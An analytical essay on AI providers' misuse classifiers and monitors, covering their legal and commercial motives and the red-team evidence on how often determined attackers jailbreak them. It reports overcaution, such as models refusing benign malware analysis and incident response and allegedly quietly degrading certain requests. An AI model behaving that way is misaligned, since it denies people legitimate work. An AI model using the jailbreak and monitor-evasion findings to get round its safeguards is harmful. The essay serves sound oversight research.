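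Anthropic has also published a measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance on ordinary work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models have identical weights, and Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards in a footnote. According to paddo, the tasks on which Fable 5.1 lost those points were unrelated to security. A company interested only in protecting itself would have had little reason to publish that footnote, though customers comparing the two models would soon have found the gap themselves.

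The notices shown to users are worded less carefully than the policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users that a safety check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. But the security researcher Graham Helton recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude Code stopped him with an error message that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". He applied for verification and got approval for dual-use work within days.

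### What the companies publish

The companies' announcements and help pages are generous with explanations of the monitors and sparing with measurements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifiers target | Four categories with dozens of examples | Shorter lists of forbidden work and of work for verified users |
| Share of use affected | At most 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch, all subjects together | "A very small portion" of traffic |
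| Blocks by field | Relative changes only | No figures |
| Harmless requests among those blocked, by field | No rates; a statement that cybersecurity does worse than some other fields | No rates |
| Harmful requests missed in live use | No estimate | No estimate |
| Appeals | A form; no figures on outcomes | Contact with support; no figures on outcomes |

Help Net Security reported that in early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and about 40% fewer biology blocks. These percentages are hard to interpret without the original number of blocks. A 60% drop could mean that a security researcher now gets two blocks a day instead of five, or two a year instead of five.

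Providers have a partial excuse for not publishing the share of harmful requests their classifiers miss. A missed request leaves no flag to count, and misuse is so rare that staff would have to read a huge random sample of conversations to find any. False positives are much easier to measure. A provider could have outside experts judge a few hundred flagged security requests and publish the share that were harmless. Publishing that figure would barely help attackers, because it doesn't reveal which wording gets through.

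International Business Times noted in *Claude Code Game Clone Ban Sparks Backlash* that Anthropic has released no figures on how often its rule against recreating games causes refusals, or how many of those refusals affect legitimate projects. According to CafeF, OpenAI has published no figures on account bans like the one log4j received. In the OpenAI forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, sergeykomlev, a developer who had received a warning, asked only that the company tell users which request triggered a warning, which part of the policy it involved and, briefly, why.

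Anthropic publishes cases of misuse that it caught. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Fable or Mythos. This is weak evidence that the stricter safeguards on Fable worked, because the June suspension meant Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of that period, and the report describes a selection of notable cases that the company detected.

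### Whether a broad block is the price of wide release

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that Anthropic had to block so much in order to release the rest. Anthropic defends this step most clearly in the case of biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because, it says, the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. By this account, the broad block allowed Anthropic to release the model in June instead of later in the year, but a slower release could have been both wide and less restrictive.

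Later figures support that reading. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, even though they block about 60% less in cybersecurity. If both claims hold for the same mix of requests, a better classifier could have provided the same protection without about 60 of every 100 cyber blocks on Fable 5.1. Anthropic replies that it did not have the better classifier yet, and that delaying the release would have made millions of people with no interest in biology or hacking wait for nothing. That is a fair reply, but Anthropic chose the release date and had obvious commercial reasons to prefer an early one, while biologists and security workers faced most of the disruption.

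Besides blocking and waiting, Anthropic could have verified professionals from the start. In its June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and promised a broader programme soon. Independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos model through the Cyber Verification Program until October, so for about four months most legitimate security professionals had no approved way to use the model's full abilities in their field.

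The providers' best reply is that the two kinds of error have very different costs. A simple comparison shows how far this goes. Blocking a request is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the request is malicious, H is the extra harm that an answer would make possible, and c is the cost of blocking an honest user. If H is 100,000 times as large as c, blocking pays even when only about one request in 100,000 is malicious. A fallback keeps c low for most people. On these assumptions, a very broad block is reasonable.

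The reasoning depends on H being the *extra* harm. If an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere, H is close to zero, however bad the attack would be. By that measure, the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report could prevent little harm, because eight other models, three of them from other companies, could already produce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic can answer that such requests fall inside its safety margin. Sound engineering reasons support having a margin, but they do not determine how wide it should be. A wider margin catches more people for whom c is not low at all.

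In October 2026, AI models refused to analyse malicious code for OpenCode, a company that makes an open-source programming tool, because the code set off their safety filters. OpenCode co-founder Dax Raad said that attackers had tried to get into the company's systems for 48 hours without a break, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026). His team got past the refusals only after OpenAI admitted them to Daybreak Blue, its programme for verified defensive work. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had the same problem during an attack in July. Anthropic's July list counts both malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign, so by that standard these refusals were errors, and they affected the people the monitors are supposed to protect.

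Providers can answer that verified access exists for this situation. It works best for defenders who sign up before they need it. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier in two days, and the attackers kept at OpenCode for the same length of time.

Blocked users can also leave. Citing Koebler (2026), Cornelißen writes in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that some security consultants have begun switching to open models such as GLM, and criminals can do the same. A broad block can therefore prevent only what the guarded model can do and the best unguarded model can't. Anthropic claims this difference is large in biology, where it says Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else. The difference is small for routine software analysis that weaker models already handle, so the case for blocking it is weak.

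## The case that the monitors protect the provider

A block that prevents little harm can still be useful to the company that imposes it. The critics' argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because engineers can sincerely believe in a filter that their company keeps mainly because courts, regulators and journalists expect one. Two older theories describe how this can happen, one from research on discrimination law and one from writing on terrorism and airport security.

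### Symbolic compliance

American civil rights law bans discrimination at work in general terms and largely leaves employers to decide how to prevent it. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers spread from firm to firm. When workers sued, employers cited these structures in their defence. Judges at first only mentioned the structures, but over time often accepted them as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, calls this symbolic compliance. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises the resulting practices as ones that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

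The theory fits best where the law is vague, nobody has a clear measure of results, and professionals turn the law into workplace procedures. AI safety meets all three conditions. Lawmakers ask for "appropriate" mitigations, no provider publishes how many harmful requests its classifiers miss, and policy staff and lawyers help write the rules.

Applied to classifiers, the theory predicts that companies will describe their monitors in detail but say little about results, that their monitoring systems will grow alike, and that regulators and judges will ask whether a monitor exists more often than whether it works. The first prediction matches what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The second is partly true, since several developers use similar cascades, but cascades also cost much less to run than the alternatives, which is enough to explain the similarity. The third matters most to whether monitors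 shield the provider, and courts and regulators have barely begun to test it.

Edelman's theory allows that some such structures may have real effects. For example, a complaints office that exists to impress judges may still resolve complaints. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* examines when symbolic structures might be effective, and *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that turning a legal duty into a management routine is not always detrimental.

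### Security theatre

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, uses "security theater" for measures that make people feel more secure without making them safer. One of his examples is the photo ID check at an office entrance, which looks like security although nobody has explained what it protects against. Frightened people want their leaders to act, and the leaders respond with visible measures, often based on the details of the last attack. Airports screen shoes and confiscate liquids, but the next attacker can use something else.

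A theatrical classifier would therefore be conspicuous, aimed at the latest incident and easy to evade by changing tactics. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report in June partly fits this description, since it targets one reported method and other models could already produce the same results. The weapons classifiers fit it poorly because they cover whole subjects and most users never notice them.

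Schneier thinks the best defences are mostly invisible, such as investigation and emergency response. He does not include broad data mining, which he contrasts with investigators following the evidence. Usage monitoring involves some of both, since scanning every conversation resembles data mining and an analyst who starts from one suspicious account is closer to an investigator.

Blocked users seldom feel safer, so if the monitors are security theatre, they must be meant to reassure the people who read the announcements. Users' irritation is poor evidence of how well a filter works. Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, points out that people can be secure without feeling secure, and vice versa.

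Critics have described Anthropic in similar terms over a different decision. In April 2026 the company limited its Mythos model to about 50 to 60 large companies, according to Protos' *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image. She objected that independent experts could not validate the company's claims about the model, and that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates or a comparison with existing security tools. Ajder, another commentator in the article, said, "I don't see this as security theatre," and found the claims substantial.

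Neither was discussing classifiers, and Khlaaf's complaint applies only partly to Fable. Anyone can now test the public model, but its classifiers block the kind of security work that Anthropic's boldest claims are based on, so checking those claims still requires the company's approval.

### What the safety laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to test the models against attack, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

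Providers can show that they comply by following a July 2025 code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. The code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and large-scale cyberattacks among the risks that signatories must assess. It gives filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation, so running a classifier is one of the most direct ways for a provider to give the Commission evidence that it complies.

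The code requires mitigations to hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. Edelman's theory predicts that this requirement will weaken in practice if officials accept a company's own account of its testing. It will have force if officials, or evaluators they trust, try to break the filters themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the pattern Edelman describes. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company therefore writes much of the standard the state will judge it by, and an ambitious framework creates more ways to break the law than a modest one. The law does limit empty promises by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. New York's RAISE Act, which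 takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

These laws give providers good reasons to run classifiers for weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, but almost no reason to stop someone from analysing the software on a television. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its clause on expert-level help to users covers weapons of mass destruction, and its cyber clause covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If legal exposure explains the blocks on reverse engineering, it must come from other laws.

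### Lawsuits over harm to people

Lawsuits are a more immediate threat to providers than the safety statutes. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

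Plaintiffs can use several legal theories, and a monitor protects the provider to a different degree under each.

| Claim | What the court asks | How a monitor can help the provider | How it can hurt the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the company take reasonable care? | It is evidence of care | A flag is evidence that the company could foresee the harm |
| Defective design | Is the product less safe than it should be? | Only by making the product safer | A filter for one subject suggests that the company could have built one for another |
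| Consumer protection | Did the company mislead the public? | It gives safety claims some basis | Claims about a weak filter can become the violation |

Negligence law gives a company the most credit for visible precautions, because the court is judging its conduct. Under strict product liability, a company's good intentions don't matter. This is one reason it matters so much whether a chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026).

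The best-known earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, does not resolve whether a chatbot is a product. National Law Review reads the ruling as holding that the chatbot was a product for these claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court let the claims proceed without deciding the question. The ruling came early in the case, which settled before the court reached the merits, so later judges can adopt either reading.

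The consumer-protection cases complicate the simple view that monitors shield the provider. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of maintaining a façade of safety, and that some complaints describe how easily users can get around certain guardrails. A company that advertises a weak monitor would give these plaintiffs evidence. A company that cares only about its legal exposure may therefore be safest running a monitor and saying very little about how well it works. The companies' published material mostly fits this pattern, though they could be equally quiet for fear of helping attackers.

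OpenAI has cited its safety measures to defend itself against a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm.

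OpenAI thus used a rule that had failed to prevent the harm to argue about who was responsible for it. This is the first step in Edelman's account, in which the defendant shows the court its policies and procedures. If judges start to treat "the user broke our rules" as an answer to a negligence claim, usage policies will become much more valuable as legal protection than as protection for users. But a company can also cite in court a precaution it adopted for good reasons, so OpenAI's use of the terms in litigation doesn't reveal why it wrote them.

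### When a flag becomes evidence

Monitoring also creates a legal problem for the provider. It leaves a record of what the provider detected, and a plaintiff can ask why the provider did not act on it.

The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could detect the crisis and had the means to stop the conversations, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, a block that protects the company.

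These are allegations, and an automated score does not mean an employee knew. The pattern is also easier to see for lawyers reading one person's messages after his death than it would have been among the messages of hundreds of millions of users. Still, account-level monitoring is supposed to catch a rising series of flags on one account.

The complaint in *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026 and excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that an automated system flagged a man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account. According to the complaint, a member of the safety team reviewed the case the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored the account. The plaintiff, his former girlfriend, says he was stalking her and that OpenAI took no action after she reported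 him in November. Her complaint cites the flag as proof that the company "knew this user was dangerous".

Human review is the main way to correct false positives, but the Doe complaint uses a reviewer's decision to overrule the classifier as evidence against the company. This gives a company worried about lawsuits a reason to keep flagged accounts closed, at the expense of honest users. Wrongly restoring an account can lead to a trial, while wrongly keeping one closed usually loses the company a subscription.

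The lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise the problem again. OpenAI's misuse scans detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and the company banned it without referring her to the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that she had evaded the ban by opening a second account.

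Seven suits followed in April and more in September. The September complaints make the shielding argument directly, alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The complaints say that the company treated deaths as an acceptable result of "protecting the corporate brand". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, took part in the original decision or that investigators report to him (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

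If the plaintiffs can prove their account, this would be the best evidence so far of a monitor protecting the provider to the detriment of others. The undisputed facts support a narrower point, that banning an account ends the company's involvement for as long as the ban holds but leaves the person as dangerous as before. A provider concerned only with its own exposure might well take no further action, but so might one whose staff honestly judged that the threat was not imminent.

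Whether a flag creates a duty to act is unsettled. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist with good reason to believe that a client poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most US states now recognise some version of this rule (Fortune, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI told the court hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases that the standard for psychotherapists should not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

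Lawfare argues that the *Tarasoff* duty can be adapted to cover AI companies, but that its limits should depend on the company's relationship with the user and on how reliable its information is. Reliability is a serious obstacle because a therapist knows the client, while a classifier that looks for something rare will often produce more false flags than correct ones. If the duty applied to every flag, companies would report many innocent people. A duty that begins when trained staff have read the conversation and found a credible threat is much easier to defend. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that staff did find such a threat.

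In a case over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make the more closely a company monitors its users, so, taken alone, it gives a provider a reason to monitor less.

But ignorance is not a safe defence either, because plaintiffs also sue over what a company should have known. Once monitoring tools are common, a company that does not use them looks careless. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene although it had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

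A monitor designed only to limit a provider's legal exposure would block automatically, keep few records and seldom involve a person. Anthropic, by contrast, employs investigators and analyses accounts over time. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, unless they have a zero-retention arrangement, according to Help Net Security. These practices give plaintiffs more records to request, so they are moderate evidence that Anthropic wants to catch misuse. The evidence is not stronger because the same records can help a company show that it took care.

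Lawsuits can also discourage a provider from loosening a safeguard. In October 2025 the Raine family amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice removed protections against suicide to increase engagement. According to their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025), this changed the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Relaxing a safeguard can look like a decision to accept the harm, so a company may face a more serious accusation for it than for never having had the safeguard. Anthropic nevertheless loosened the biology classifier on Fable 5 in August and reported fewer cyber blocks on Fable 5.2, although this legal risk would favor only making classifiers stricter. Commercial pressure or a real concern for lawful users must have outweighed the risk.

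### Copyright and digital locks

None of these suits concerns reverse engineering. Tom's Hardware, which suggested that fear of software makers explains the blocks of autumn 2026, cites no lawsuit or threat of one. It does mention a wave of AI-made clones of products such as Adobe's suite and Microsoft Office 365, which gives software makers a reason to be angry. The relevant law is more lenient toward people who reverse engineer a product than toward those who supply the tools.

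Analysing a program usually means copying it, and copyright covers the copy. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had disassembled Sega's game code to make its own games run on Sega's console. A US appeals court held that this was fair use, because disassembly was the only way to reach the program's unprotected functional parts and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them. The EU's Software Directive of 2009 also permits decompiling a program where that is indispensable for making another program work with it, and a licence can't take this right away.

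Digital locks come under a separate rule, section 1201 of the US copyright statute. One part of the section forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a work. Another forbids supplying a technology, product or service for breaking locks if any of three conditions holds:

1. The supplier designed or produced it primarily for that purpose.
2. It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that purpose.
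3. The supplier markets it for that purpose.

A general-purpose coding agent meets none of the three on any natural reading, but a product built on the agent and sold for removing licence checks could easily meet all three. Many programs have no technical protection to bypass, so ordinary decompilation of them doesn't involve section 1201.

Congress wrote exemptions into the section. Subsection (f) lets a lawful user break a lock to make an independently written program work with the locked one, and lets people make and share tools for that purpose. Subsection (j) does much the same for security testing that the computer's owner has authorized. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions. Current ones cover good-faith security research and breaking the locks on a smart television to run lawfully obtained apps.

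The temporary exemptions are the best legal argument for the view that the monitors shield the provider. They excuse the person who breaks the lock but not whoever supplies the tool. A television owner may therefore be acting lawfully while the company whose model writes the unlocking code has to rely on the three conditions above or on subsection (f). A cautious lawyer could advise the company to block the request even though the customer has done nothing wrong.

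Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device or service supplied. A provider held liable for helping 10,000 people would therefore owe between $2 million and $25 million. A large AI company could easily pay that, though a finding of liability would invite more claims, and an injunction could force it to change its product. The exposure is large enough to explain some caution about digital locks but much too small to explain a general block on analysing binaries.

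A monitor built to reduce copyright risk would stop users from removing licence checks, breaking copy protection and cloning commercial products (the rule against recreating games is an example). It would not need to stop them from analysing malware, whose makers will not sue, or from reading a crash report. Tom's Hardware lists a user's claim that Claude refused to analyse a simple Windows crash dump. If the claim is accurate, a cyber classifier reacting to low-level code is a better explanation than concern about a lawsuit from Microsoft.

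### Blocking rivals from copying the model

Some classifiers protect a commercial interest more directly. Anthropic runs one against distillation, the training of another model on Claude's outputs. A competitor can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities at a fraction of what they cost to develop, so the classifier protects Anthropic's revenue, whatever else it does. This benefit differs from protection against lawsuits or bad publicity, although critics often treat the two as one.

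Anthropic also gives a safety reason. A distilled copy can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. At the launch of Fable 5, Protos reported, the company warned that authoritarian countries could use distillation and that the method "could indirectly lead to the proliferation of near-frontier AI capabilities". The argument is coherent, because Fable's classifiers would prevent much less harm if anyone could cheaply copy the model without them.

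The argument's strength depends on what the copy can do. If the copy gains abilities that matter for weapons or serious cyberattacks and that open models lack, stopping distillation does control risk. If it mostly gains the ability to write emails or ordinary code, stopping distillation mainly protects the provider's business. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. That is a large reduction, but the figure doesn't measure the dangerous abilities of the resulting copies, which may have fallen by much less.

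Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids training other AI models on Claude's outputs without its permission, whether or not the developer plans to add safeguards. A rule designed only for safety would treat a careful competitor differently from a careless one. A broad ban is easier to enforce, since Anthropic can hardly inspect every rival's safeguards, but a company with no interest in safety would choose the same ban.

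In June the former Palantir biology specialist Nabeel S. Qureshi complained that Anthropic was "invisibly nerfing any requests that target frontier LLM development", Protos reported. His complaint was about help with building language models, rather than distillation, and it matches the hidden degradation that Anthropic withdrew soon after Fable 5's launch. Blocking this work hampers rivals who use Claude. Doing it secretly made a commercial motive more plausible, because customers who don't know that the tool is underperforming have no reason to take their work elsewhere.

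Anthropic went further with Fable 5.2 and limited the model itself. According to Help Net Security, the company held back gains during training in areas that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures, and kept performance there roughly level with Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 shares the same underlying model, so the limit also affects Anthropic's most trusted customers. Anthropic gives up more this way than it would with a classifier, which can block some users and spare others. The limit still benefits the company commercially by denying rivals a better research tool, but it also makes Anthropic's own product less capable than it could have been.

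### Whether liability produces real precaution

Providers have a good answer to much of this. Even if fear of lawsuits explains the monitors, a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, just as people drive more safely when they expect to pay for accidents. Liability is meant to make self-interest and public safety coincide. If it works, we can infer little about whether a monitor protects anyone from the fact that it exists for legal reasons.

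Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change how AI companies behave. After the Raine suit, OpenAI made several changes, including a bar on discussing suicide with users under 18, but it relaxed some of its restrictions on mental-health topics a month later, according to Thubron. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that when the first Tumbler Ridge families sued in April, the company said it had already improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes, because OpenAI also faced bad publicity at the time.

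The earlier rule for when a block is worthwhile, p × H > (1 − p) × c, can show where the argument breaks down. It counts the whole of the extra harm H and of the honest user's cost c, as society would, but a company bears only part of each. Let q be the share of the harm that it expects to pay for, through damages or lost reputation, and r the share of the honest user's loss that it feels, mostly through cancelled subscriptions. From the company's point of view, blocking pays when

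p × q × H > (1 − p) × r × c

If q and r are equal, they cancel out and the company makes the same choice society would. The company blocks too much if q is larger than r, and too little if q is smaller.

If H is again 100,000 times c, society should block requests when at least about one in 100,000 is malicious. A company that expects to pay for all the harm but bears only a tenth of its users' losses will block when one in a million is malicious. A company that expects to pay for 1% of the harm and bears half of its users' losses will block only when at least about one in 2,000 is malicious.

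The second company is a realistic model for many kinds of misuse. The victims of a data theft rarely learn that the intruder used a particular model, and people spied on with stalkerware may never find out. Liability is also limited for the most extreme harms, because an attack with a biological weapon could cause far more damage than any company could pay for. Even if a lawsuit were certain, q would be well below 1. Liability is therefore weakest for the harms that providers cite most often, and a company that spends heavily on weapons classifiers is probably responding to something besides the prospect of damages, possibly safety law, reputation or sincere concern.

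Deterrence also fails if courts treat the mere existence of a classifier as reasonable care. A provider can then reduce q without preventing any harm, and it has no legal reason to pay for a better classifier. In Edelman's account, an employer could similarly lower its legal risk with a complaints procedure that did little for workers. Courts and regulators can address this by looking at results, such as how easily testers can break the classifier and what share of its flags are right. Lawsuits may help, because plaintiffs can demand internal records that companies do not publish.

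The most predictable failure is that liability can push a provider to block work that the law allows. People whom a classifier wrongly blocks have little legal recourse, because the company's terms let it refuse requests and each person's loss is usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. For example, the owner of a television who can't get help removing its advertising has no practical claim against Anthropic or OpenAI, but the manufacturer could sue either company for helping. Even a weak lawsuit costs a company more than a lost subscription.

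## Whether the classifiers stop determined misusers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to try to break its classifiers, which a company that wanted them only as legal cover would have little reason to do. Government and independent testers have also attacked the safeguards of several companies. Anthropic's own tests mostly concern classifiers for weapons of mass destruction. For cybersecurity, much of the evidence comes from attacks that customers carried out before the company caught them.

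### Anthropic's red teaming

For their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. The participants received ten forbidden questions about weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% confidence range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nobody got answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nobody got more than six.

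The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold a product with it. The researchers tested the more usable version with automated attacks, and the system refused over 95% of them with the classifiers, compared with 14% without. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, had found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers. The 2025 paper reports none, so Anthropic is probably referring to a later round.

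For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected details. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if its answers to more than five of the eight questions each scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
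|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Anthropic's claim that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half comes from the first two rows and rests on very few finds. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older system, luck alone would have produced two or fewer finds about one time in five. The three newer systems together had eight finds in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the old rate and harder to attribute to luck. In the later rounds Anthropic also gave attackers practice questions and the grading lists, which should have made the newer systems look worse. The last row has too little data to show that the final system is more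 robust than the two before it, because at their rate the same number of attempts would have produced only about two finds.

The time attackers needed doesn't rise steadily with newer systems either. The four attacks that fully broke the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the attackers' own estimates. The one that fully broke the exchange classifier took 100 hours, but the only high-risk attack found against the final system took 30. That is less than a working week for one skilled person, although the attack did not get the system to answer all eight questions.

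The zeros in the last column cover only people in the bounty programme. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally gets 74% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell to 49% under one attack method and 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get a wrong answer, but the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

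### Tests by outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken the safeguards of every system it has reported testing. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

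AISI's experts also broke OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that their method drew forbidden content on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model works as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, says that breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, probably in the same test. This is a serious failure, because Anthropic's grading treats a universal jailbreak like this one as the worst kind.

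Government testers found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company responded by changing the design of its safeguards instead of only patching the one weakness. (CAISI is the US government's counterpart to AISI.)

For Fable 5, the outside evidence is more favourable but disputed. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model, and that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had claimed a bypass soon after the launch, but Anthropic answered that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. People also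 disagreed about how severe the Amazon bypass was. Sources told Axios that it exposed capabilities that threatened national security, while Anthropic called it borderline.

A test by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026 is the best available comparison between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They ran these against four flagship models in five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted an attack as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one subject.

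| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The differences between providers are large enough to be evidence about motive. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both available with much weaker safeguards, so Anthropic and OpenAI could apparently have done far less and still sold their models. FAR.AI had previously red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which could have biased its results. But the published results also include zeros for OpenAI, and the gap is too wide for a small bias to explain.

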